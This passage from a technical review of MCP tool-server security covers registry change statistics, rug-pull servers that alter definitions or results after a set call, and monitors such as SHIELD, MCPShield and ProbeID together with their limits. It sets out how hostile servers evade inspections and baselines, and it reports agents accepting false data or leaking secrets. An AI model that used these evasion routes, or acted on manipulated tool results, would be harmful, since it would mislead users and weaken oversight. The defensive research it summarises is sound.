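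To measure how quickly entries change, Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 snapshots taken over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time. Bharti followed groups of servers from different starting dates and counted those whose entry differed at least once from its starting version:

| Time since the starting date | Any change to the entry | Changed description |
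|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable, because only servers listed near the start could be followed for 89 days.

The same servers change repeatedly, so the daily rate is a poor guide to how many servers change over a month. The 5% of servers that changed most often produced 61% of all changes, and 75% of servers never changed. On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. If every server were equally likely to change each day, the share that changed within 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%, which is three times the measured figure. New entries also changed more often than old ones. In a group that Bharti could follow throughout, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 by the tenth week.

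Kraishan's census used an August 2026 snapshot of 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Of these, 4,547 (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or remote address between versions. That percentage leaves out servers with a single version. As a share of the whole registry, 4,547 servers is 21%, which is consistent with Bharti's finding that most servers never change.

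Kraishan classed the changes at 40.6% of the multi-version servers as silent, meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Any rewritten description counts, and about nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had rewritten theirs. Most of this category is therefore ordinary editing rather than concealment, and anyone can see it by comparing two versions.

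In all, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry name but changed their remote address to one on a different host. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine migrations, but the registry cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover. A client that looks up the address again would connect to the new host under the approved name, while one that stored the address at installation would keep contacting the old host. A client should therefore ask for approval again when the host changes, even if the tool definitions match.

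Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity security finding. This is a correlation, and Kraishan suggests that poor development practices may cause both. Code size may also contribute, because larger code bases had more findings and the comparison did not adjust for size. Most of the high-severity findings were servers exposed to the network without authentication, and none was tool poisoning. Silent changes may help a reviewer find carelessly built servers, but this result is not evidence that servers that change are more likely to be hostile.

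### A scan that found no poisoned tools

Kraishan scanned public source code for 14,353 of the servers and found no overt tool poisoning. If the scanner recognised every case, the true share of overtly poisoned servers would be below about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

The scan looked for poisoning in tool definitions recovered from the code, but Kraishan recovered definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. If the scanner could detect poisoning only in those, the upper limit rises to about 0.09% of repositories. Kraishan checked 414 of the scanner's results by hand, but because the scanner detected no poisoning, the check could not show how often it recognises poisoning. The scanner searched for four text patterns, which an attacker can avoid by wording an instruction differently.

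Even a perfect scan of the public code could miss poisoning. The Deadbugz source contained its harmful text, but other attackers can leave theirs out of the public copy or add it in a release after the scan.

The result suggests that few developers openly publish poisoned descriptions, but none of these studies measures what share of changes is hostile.

### Sixty-five changes and one reviewer

To see why this share matters, suppose a company pins 200 tools and their developers modify 65 of them over some period, the proportion that Liu and colleagues found. Suppose also that one change in 1,000 is hostile, a rate assumed for the arithmetic.

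The expected number of hostile changes is then 65 × 0.001, or 0.065. The chance that all 65 changes are honest is 0.999⁶⁵, or about 94%. The company would expect one hostile change in about 15 such periods, during which its reviewer would read about 1,000 changes.

Suppose also that the reviewer recognises 90% of hostile changes and mistakenly rejects 2% of honest ones. In one period, the reviewer would reject an average of 1.3 honest changes and 0.06 hostile ones. Only about 4% of the rejections would be correct, although the reviewer is quite accurate. The result depends strongly on the assumed share of hostile changes:

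| Hostile share of changes | Chance of at least one among 65 | Share of rejected changes that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The middle row also shows why reviewers stop reading the changes. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time and usually see no bad result for years. Reviewers get almost no practice at recognising attacks, and colleagues waiting for their tools complain when reviewers mistakenly reject an honest change.

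The review may still be worthwhile, because rejecting an honest change may delay an update by a day, while approving a hostile one may expose the company's passwords. The share of changes that are hostile is also likely to differ between publishers, so it makes sense to spend more time reviewing an unknown publisher's server than an official reference server.

### Making each warning easier to judge

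Showing only what changed in the text, as in the formatter example, would save the company's reviewer time. If reading a whole definition takes five minutes and reading a changed sentence takes one, the 65 reviews would take about an hour instead of five and a half.

A difference view is less effective against gradual changes. A publisher could ask for a selected paragraph in one release, the whole document in the next and related files in a third. Each change looks small compared with the version the user last approved. A client can counter this by also keeping the first approved definition and showing the total change since then.

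Ranking changes by risk reduces the number of approval requests. Ameur and colleagues designed a rule that compares the old and new input schemas and asks for approval if the new one lets the agent send values that the old one did not allow, or if the software cannot decide whether it does. A change that only narrows the allowed values passes without approval.

Their example is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's machine. One release added an argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets a command. Every earlier call still worked, so a developer would consider the update compatible. But a company's restrictions on commands, if written for one shell, may not hold in another. The rule would require asking the user about the new argument.

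On the 39 servers, the rule would have required 645 new approvals, compared with 1,197 for pinning only the input schemas and 2,004 for pinning whole definitions. At the same ratio of 645 to 2,004, the hypothetical company's 65 questions would fall to about 21.

Much of the reduction in questions, however, comes from ignoring descriptions. The rule would have allowed the change in the WhatsApp demonstration, where Invariant Labs' server rewrote only a description. Adding back the 807 edits to descriptions and titles brings the total to at least 1,452 questions, only 28% fewer than with full pinning. The rule also triggers a question when a tool loses its read-only label but not when it gains one, although a false read-only label can turn off confirmation prompts in some clients. The rule is therefore useful for deciding which schema changes to read first, but a client still has to check descriptions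 and annotations separately.

Ameur and colleagues did not test the rule on users, and they acknowledge that 645 questions in 21 months could still lead people to approve without reading. They surveyed eight clients, developer kits and scanners, and none of the six whose behaviour they could determine prompted users for approval again when an input schema widened. MCP-Scan, the early pinning tool, compared only descriptions until its developers removed that feature.

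### Publishing versioned definitions

A public record of tool definitions would let many users share the work of one review. Kraishan recommends that the registry store every version of a server's tool definitions and provide the differences in a form that clients can read. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, proposes a public log where publishers can add new definitions but cannot remove old ones. Web browsers already use similar logs to detect wrongly issued website certificates.

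With such a record, a client could compare the definition it receives with the published one. Suppose honest developers in the hypothetical example publish 95% of their changes before their servers send them, while the attacker sends unpublished text to selected users. About three honest changes would remain unpublished. An unpublished change would have about a 2% chance of being hostile, 20 times the original rate, so it would deserve much closer attention.

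The attacker could defeat the comparison by publishing the harmful definition too, but this would leave a permanent copy for other reviewers to find. The attacker would also no longer be able to show inspectors a clean definition while secretly sending users another. Servers that offer different tools to different accounts would have to publish every variant, or their users would get false alarms.

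Clients would need to compare the definitions themselves, because version numbers don't reliably show what has changed. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on software packages, cites a study of npm in which 61 of 64 changes that broke other programs came in releases not numbered as major. A record of definitions would not cover what tools return, either. *ProbeID* (2026) reports seven tools whose behaviour drifted over 77 days while their servers' version numbers stayed the same.

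No large historical record of tool definitions seems to exist yet. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) gathered 284,845 tool records in *MCP-Eco*, but their dataset is a single snapshot from June 2026. They plan to preserve successive versions in later releases.

### When to audit again

An auditor with limited time might begin with the servers that have changed most often. Bharti tested this by ranking servers by how often they changed in the first 44 or 60 days, then checking which ones changed afterwards. The top 5% included 26% to 29% of the already listed servers whose entries later changed, five to six times as many as a random 5% would.

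The ranking worked less well for descriptions, catching only 19% to 22% of the listed servers that later changed theirs. Servers that had changed their description before were more likely to change it again, but there were few of them. In the 44-day test, only 613 of 12,193 servers had a past description change, and auditing 5% of servers covered almost all of them. The ranking had no past changes to use for the rest. About half of all later description changes were on servers that joined the registry after the ranking, so the ranking caught only about 10% of the total.

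Bharti instead proposes storing a fingerprint of the description with each audit result and auditing again as soon as the fingerprint changes. In the last 30 days of the study, this would have required about 39 new audits a day. A periodic sweep of the whole registry would cover new arrivals and anything the first check missed. For about 19,000 servers, a weekly sweep requires about 2,700 audits a day and a monthly one about 630. Bharti runs a commercial scanner, so has an interest in repeated audits, but released the data and code behind these figures.

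An audit can also be out of date from the start if the scanner reads an old copy of the registry. Of the scanner's 18,543 stored results, 747 referred to descriptions that the registry no longer published, and about half of these were already outdated when the scanner produced them, for this reason. Scanning more often does little to fix this unless the registry copy is also current.

The policy is harder to apply to tool definitions. An auditor can easily download all the registry's descriptions and compare their fingerprints, but has to contact each server to learn whether its tools have changed, and many servers can't be reached this way. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen local servers from npm, once each and without credentials. Of these, 48.8% started and completed the opening exchange, 37.5% failed to start properly,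 and 13.3% needed credentials.

In Sohail's small sample of remote servers from June 2025, 63 of the 76 reachable servers required a login before they would list their tools, so a public sweep without accounts would have missed all 63, including any that had changed. The number of servers to check is also growing. Afsar counted 16,548 servers in the registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of about 195 a day.

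For a company with 200 approved tools, comparing definitions in its own clients at every refresh is more practical because the clients already have the necessary accounts. A full sweep of the registry better suits the registry's operator or a security firm, which can look for problems in servers the company has not yet installed. However, a sweep that only lists tools would miss a server like Deadbugz.

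## Servers that keep their descriptions and change their results

Pinning cannot detect a server that keeps its definitions and changes its results. Suppose the text formatter keeps Monday's description word for word but, from Friday on, changes one digit of every bank account number in the letters it tidies. The fingerprint of the definition still matches, so the client passes the tool on to the model. A scanner that looks for text addressed to the model would also miss the change, because a wrong digit contains no instruction.

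### False results from call N onwards

TrustShiftProbe, a benchmark that Rostamzadeh and colleagues published in August 2026, tests agents against servers of this kind. If *r*(*t*) is the honest result of call *t*, the server returns:

- *r*(*t*) if *t* < *N*
- *A*(*r*(*t*)) if *t* ≥ *N*

*A* stands for the attacker's alteration. With *N* = 4, the first three results are unaltered and all later ones are altered. With *N* = 0, every result is altered. Only the number of calls triggers the change, as in Deadbugz, but here the tool's description, schema and permissions stay the same.

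The benchmark combines nine kinds of attack with four domains: financial analysis, navigation, browser automation and code repositories. Each combination has ten tasks, for a total of 360. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the tasks and recorded the true and false values for each, so a program can score the agent's answer by exact matching. Every task needs several tool calls, so the agent can reach call *N*.

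Rostamzadeh and colleagues count only the sessions in which the agent received an altered result. The attack succeeds if the agent accepts the false value in its final answer, and fails if the answer is correct or the agent explicitly reports the manipulation. As with MCPTox, the score does not measure how often agents would encounter such a server.

The attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average across six models, ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1. With SHIELD, a monitor from the same researchers, the average success rate fell to 42.7%. None of the six models is still among the strongest, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The tasks mostly involve looking things up, and none includes an irreversible action such as a payment.

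### False data worked better than requests for secrets

The averages conceal large differences between the nine attacks:

| What the server did from call *N* on | Average success | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Returned nothing, or timed out | 99% | 99% |
| Imitated a partly failed permission check and left out handling rules | 94% | 40% |
| Removed privacy or redaction instructions from the data | 91% | 43% |
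| Returned real data about the wrong company, place or repository | 91% | 74% |
| Reversed a value or the order of the records | 88% | 38% |
| Shifted the data gradually over several calls | 77% | 40% |
| Cut results short, as if another service had failed | 53% | 37% |
| Tried to collect secrets in small pieces | 24% | 12% |
| Tried to obtain keys or similar secrets in one step | 9% | 7% |

Attacks that supplied false data usually succeeded, while attempts to extract secrets usually failed. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to resist commands inside tool results, but the models still accept the data in those results as fact. This explanation is plausible, though the benchmark does not test it.

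Two results don't fit the pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 gave up secrets to the piecemeal attack in 54.8% of sessions, while GPT-5 never did. Agents also usually passed on restricted information when a server removed the redaction instructions from its data. An agent that refuses a command to fetch a password may therefore still leak confidential data that isn't marked as confidential.

The attack in the first row of the table makes agents look easier to deceive than they are. An agent cannot answer correctly from data it never receives, and a blank result gives it little reason to report manipulation. Without that attack, the average attack success rate would be about 66%, or 36% with SHIELD.

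### Whether the honest phase matters

Rostamzadeh and colleagues call the high success rate "direct evidence" that the honest phase, rather than the false result, lowers the agent's resistance. They argue that an agent would refuse the same manipulation far more readily on the first call.

To test this, they would have to run the same tasks with *N* = 0 and compare the success rates. They report no such run and do not break the results down by *N*, though they propose an experiment that varies it as a next step. The overall rate of 69.5% is compatible with an honest phase making agents more trusting, having no effect, or even helping them notice the change by giving them earlier results to compare with.

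Other experiments show that agents often believe false results even when the tool has not returned correct ones first. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results that three tools returned to 14 models. In one web search, they replaced the name of Germany's current chancellor with that of a former one. Agents repeated plausible false answers from web search 68.0% of the time. The rate was 40.1% for false claims in another model's summaries, and 35.5% for wrong numbers from a tool that runs code.

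Even on search questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool, it adopted the false answer 56.4% of the time. The researchers also tested four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5, on a smaller set of questions. Each adopted about half of the false search results.

The two studies used different tasks, so the similarity between 68.0% and 69.5% means little. But Yang and colleagues show that a tool can mislead an agent without first returning honest results. An honest phase most clearly helps the attacker by getting the server past an inspection that ends before call *N*.

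### SHIELD's three tiers

SHIELD sits between the client and the server and examines each result before the model reads it. It has no list of correct answers. Instead, it uses the early results of a session to learn what the server's results normally look like, then checks later ones in three tiers:

1. **Structure.** SHIELD looks for missing data, such as an empty list from a tool that used to return records, or an error about an item the tool found earlier in the session. It also searches for suspicious field names from a fixed list.
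2. **Statistics.** It compares numbers, fields and record counts with those in the early results. The permitted range for a number depends on the spread of the middle half of the earlier values.
3. **Meaning.** A language model compares the result with an early example, the user's task and the item requested, and rates it clean, suspicious or compromised.

For example, suppose the middle half of a tool's earlier prices lies between 98 and 102, a spread of 4. If SHIELD allowed three times that spread on either side, it would flag a price below 86 or above 114, so a false price of 105 would pass the second tier.

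When a warning is serious enough, SHIELD withholds the result and gives the agent an error message. This does not recover the missing data, but it can still help. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents that receive persistently misleading tool feedback can do worse than agents that receive no feedback.

The published reduction to 42.7% reflects only warnings from SHIELD's first two tiers, so it does not measure the third, which is meant to catch gradual changes and plausible data about the wrong item. Attacks that returned plausible data about the wrong item still succeeded 74.0% of the time. A language model might catch such an attack if the result names the wrong company. If the server puts the right company's name on another company's figures, the model could catch it only if it already knew the correct figures.

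SHIELD also had little effect on repository tasks, where the success rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. For browser tasks, it fell from 70.6% to 26.8%. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of repository results, which have many fields that vary in honest use, making a small alteration harder to find.

SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest calls, which its designers consider low. If these errors were independent, a session of 15 honest calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.923¹⁵). SHIELD may also perform worse against unfamiliar attacks than it did on the benchmark, because its designers used their own catalogue of attacks to choose the suspicious field names for the first tier.

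### Clean baselines and slow changes

Delaying an attack until after inspection helps a server get approved, but it also makes the attack easier to detect later. While the server still returns accurate results, a monitor such as SHIELD collects a clean baseline, and a sudden change stands out against it. If a server returns false results from its first call, the monitor includes them in its baseline of normal behaviour.

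The defender has to keep that baseline between sessions, however. SHIELD builds a new one in every session, while a malicious server may store its call count from one session to the next. The server could then reach call *N* in the first session and return only altered results in the second, and SHIELD would build its new baseline from those. Storing a baseline from the first sessions after approval would avoid this.

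Gradual changes are harder to detect. If a server inflates a reported price by a further 1% with each call, the price is about 64% too high after 50 calls, although no single step looks unusual. A monitor that adds each accepted result to its baseline will gradually treat the inflated prices as normal. One that keeps its original baseline will eventually raise an alarm, but it will also raise one when a tool correctly reports a similar rise in the real price.

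SHIELD roughly halved the success of TrustShiftProbe's gradual attack, but each session had at most 15 tool calls, which left little room for a slow change. Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a patient attacker could keep every step below the threshold, and leave it to later work to measure how slow the change would have to be.

### MCPShield's repeated examinations

*MCPShield*, published in February 2026, describes a system that examines a server before, during and after use. Before use, the agent makes trial calls to each tool (four by default) with harmless arguments it invents, and a language model judges whether the results fit the tool's description. MCPShield rejects the server if too many of the calls look malicious.

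Trial calls have the limits of any short test. MCPShield also marks them as mock calls, so a malicious server that reads the mark can behave well until the trial ends. One of the test servers in the MCPShield paper secretly changed files and made outgoing connections, but only during real calls. *Trust No Tool* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent accepts or rejects a tool after three exploratory interactions, and acknowledges that its cases are simpler than fully hidden triggers in production.

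During use, MCPShield runs the server in a sandbox, blocks forbidden actions immediately, and has a language model review the permitted ones. A server that reads an unrelated private file can therefore look suspicious even if its result is correct.

After a tool is used, MCPShield checks the record of earlier calls for changes in behaviour. By default, the first five calls form the baseline, and a language model then compares recent calls with it after every third call. The model rates the change from 1 to 5 and is told that a change alone is not malicious. A high rating requires behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects.

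With this schedule, the checks come after calls 8, 11 and 14. If a server changes at call 9, the agent may use three altered results before the next check. If it changes at call 5, the baseline includes an altered result.

The researchers tested MCPShield on 16 rug pulls with a delayed switch, like that of the weather server described earlier. Every attack succeeded without MCPShield. The average share of attacks it stopped ranged from 78.5% with the model Kimi-K2 to 97.5% with DeepSeek V3.2.

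The repeated comparison accounted for only part of this success. Depending on the model, it stopped 1% to 27% of the attacks, the sandbox stage stopped 35% to 58%, and the trial calls stopped the rest. These shares reflect the order of the checks, since a server that fails an early check never reaches a later one. Still, most of the protection came from watching what the program did on the machine, rather than from reviewing its record over time.

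According to the paper's abstract, MCPShield avoids false positives, but the paper's results do not support this for every model. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 2.4% of harmless servers on average, DeepSeek V3.2 about 19% and Qwen3-235B about 29%. DeepSeek's high detection rate may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to reject servers.

MCPShield is also better suited to detecting harmful actions than false data. The paper assumes the defender runs the server and can record its file access and network connections, which is not possible with a remote server. Even a server on the defender's own machine can change a digit in its answer without opening a file or making a network connection, so the sandbox may record nothing unusual.

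### ProbeID's recorded answers

*ProbeID*, published in October 2026, describes a system that checks whether a tool's results have changed. When a company approves a tool, the system makes up to 512 test calls and stores the inputs and answers. Later it secretly selects some of these inputs, sends them again and compares the new answers with the stored ones.

Some differences are harmless, so ProbeID first removes details such as timestamps and request numbers and puts fields in a fixed order. It then gives each pair of answers a distance from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and averages these over the *m* test inputs:

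*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₘ*) / *m*

If *D* is above a threshold, ProbeID refuses the tool. The threshold allows for the tool's normal variation, which ProbeID measures by repeating the calls at approval.

If a changed tool gives wrong answers to a share *φ* of inputs, the chance that *m* random test inputs include at least one it gets wrong is 1 − (1 − *φ*)*ᵐ*. When 30% of answers are wrong, eight inputs find a wrong answer about 94% of the time. The researchers measured 93% in a live test with a tool that adds numbers. The same formula applies to a server that misbehaves in a random share of sessions, but here the stored answer also lets ProbeID recognise a false value that looks plausible.

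Averaging can hide a small change in a large answer. In one experiment, a server altered one field in a 40-record reply, and the distance was only 0.002. A stricter rule that counts any difference as a mismatch avoids this problem, but it also flags more of the normal variation in honest servers' results.

The researchers also replaced four servers with altered copies and gave an agent 16 tasks that used them. The copies had the same names and descriptions as the originals, so pinning would not have noticed the replacement. To find the false values, the researchers repeated the agent's calls on the original servers:

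| Check before the agent uses a tool | Calls with false values | Tasks with at least one | Test calls made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Average distance, up to 512 inputs | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
| Any difference, up to 32 inputs | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

Neither check refused any tools while the original servers were running. The stricter rule gave similar protection with about a fifteenth as many test calls. However, these figures come from single runs on a small set of tasks, and the researchers chose the stricter rule after seeing how it performed on the same tools.

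All the false values that survived the stricter rule came from two tools, and more test calls of the same kind would not have caught them. One tool calculated a property of a table of numbers that the agent had created earlier. ProbeID's test inputs named tables that did not exist, so the original and the altered copy returned the same error. The other tool converted units in batches, and ProbeID could generate only seven different inputs for it, none of which used the altered conversions.

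The benchmark scored every task as a success, with or without the attack's false values, because it measured whether the agent appeared to complete the task. A company that measures its agents this way could receive wrong figures for months without seeing its scores fall.

### Changed answers under unchanged versions

The seven drifting tools mentioned earlier, whose servers kept their version numbers, were among 59 that the researchers behind ProbeID followed on 16 real servers. The researchers repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks and found three kinds of change:

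- Three weather tools changed because the weather and the forecasts did.
- Three tools gave differently worded error messages after a reinstallation. The servers had the same version numbers, but they allowed a range of versions for a library they depended on.
- A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation drifted steadily. Its distance from the recorded answers rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days.

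The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of these changes. Reviewers already have to judge honest changes in definitions, and these changes add to that work. They also show that a recorded answer can become outdated, and some tools, such as those for weather or share prices, are meant to give new answers. Replaying old calls therefore suits tools whose answers should stay the same, such as unit converters or archives.

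Recording more calls improves coverage. When the researchers applied the stricter rule to the final week's answers, it rejected only three of the seven changed tools. For three of the other four, they had recorded only one test input each, too few for the rule to reject anything.

*ProbeID* also assumes that the tool was trustworthy when the company recorded its answers. If the server was already returning false data, the system will treat that data as correct. For a tool with memory, such as a counter, each test has to start from the same state, so the company needs a copy it can reset. Test calls must also not delete real files or send real messages.

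A malicious server may also recognise the tests. ProbeID keeps its test inputs secret, but a server that receives the same inputs repeatedly can learn them and answer only those correctly. Because a server may count calls by account, the company should also run the tests under the agent's own account after a period of normal use.

### Limits on what the agent may do

None of these monitors catches every false result, so a company also has to limit what a deceived agent can do, starting with its credentials. An agent that answers questions about invoices needs to read them, but it does not need permission to change a supplier's bank details or read the payroll. Without that permission, if a tool result leads the agent to try, the accounting system rejects the request. A credential that expires after the task also gives a thief less time to use it.

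A person can confirm each action that the agent does need to take, such as a payment. The confirmation should show the important details, including the full recipient and any attached data. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the stolen messages were outside the visible part of the dialog.

A third limit applies to outgoing data. MCPShield's sandbox blocks all network addresses by default, and a language model decides which ones a call requires. A fixed list from an administrator is less flexible, but it removes the risk that a malicious server could persuade the model to permit its address. Neither method helps if the data leaves through a trusted e-mail or messaging tool. For those tools, the company has to restrict recipients or inspect the messages.

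Narayan and colleagues propose ChainWatch, a monitor that checks sequences of calls. One of its rules blocks an outgoing call if it carries data that the agent read from a sensitive source within the previous few calls. This could stop an agent that reads a password file and then tries to post its contents to a website, even if each call is permitted on its own. Uncompromised agents also read documents and send them to people, however, so the rule could raise many false alarms. Narayan and colleagues have not yet built or tested ChainWatch, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

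All three limits make theft harder, but they do not correct false data. Rostamzadeh and colleagues write that isolation tools "mediate access, not content". In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the outside server had permission to check suppliers' bank details. If it kept its description but confirmed a false account number, it would need no extra access, and no confidential data would have to leave the company. An employee asked to approve the payment would see the false number and might have no reason to doubt it. A payment limit would only cap the loss.

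### Checking against a second source

The agent can check the answers to some questions itself. *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes two examples from tests with corrupted mathematical tools. One agent asked for the value of 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3 and received 88/5. It worked out that the answer should be 16, repeated the call and got 16. Another asked for the solutions of a quadratic equation and received only one. It factored the equation, found the second solution and checked both.

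Repeating the call worked in the first example because the tool returned the correct result the second time. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, studied what happens when it does not. They gave agents questions about small data tables and altered what the tools returned, but left the tables intact. In one example, a tool attached the highest revenue, $450,000, to the wrong store. The amount was correct, so the agent had to look at the original rows to find the error and could not rely on checking whether the amount was plausible.

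When results were altered, the share of tasks that agents solved fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agents. An ordinary second attempt often helped if only the first result was false, even without an instruction to check. When later results could also be false, some agents checked and still gave the wrong answer. A server that has passed call *N* resembles the second case, so calling it again may only return the same false result.

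A second source therefore has to be independent of the first. Two servers that buy their share prices from the same supplier will repeat the same errors, and a dishonest operator can run two servers under different names. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a case with no attacker, in which a validation step for satellite data looked like a separate check but was not.

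The agent also has to act on the disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that telling agents to verify results made them less likely to adopt false ones from each of the three tools, and reduced their accuracy only a little when the results were correct. But some agents questioned a false result in their reasoning, even stated the right answer, and then gave the user the false one without a warning.

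It is safer to have ordinary software compare important values. Before a payment, for example, the accounting system can compare the account number with the one in the company's own list of approved suppliers. If the two differ, it can stop the payment and show both numbers to an employee, who can call the supplier on a phone number already on file.
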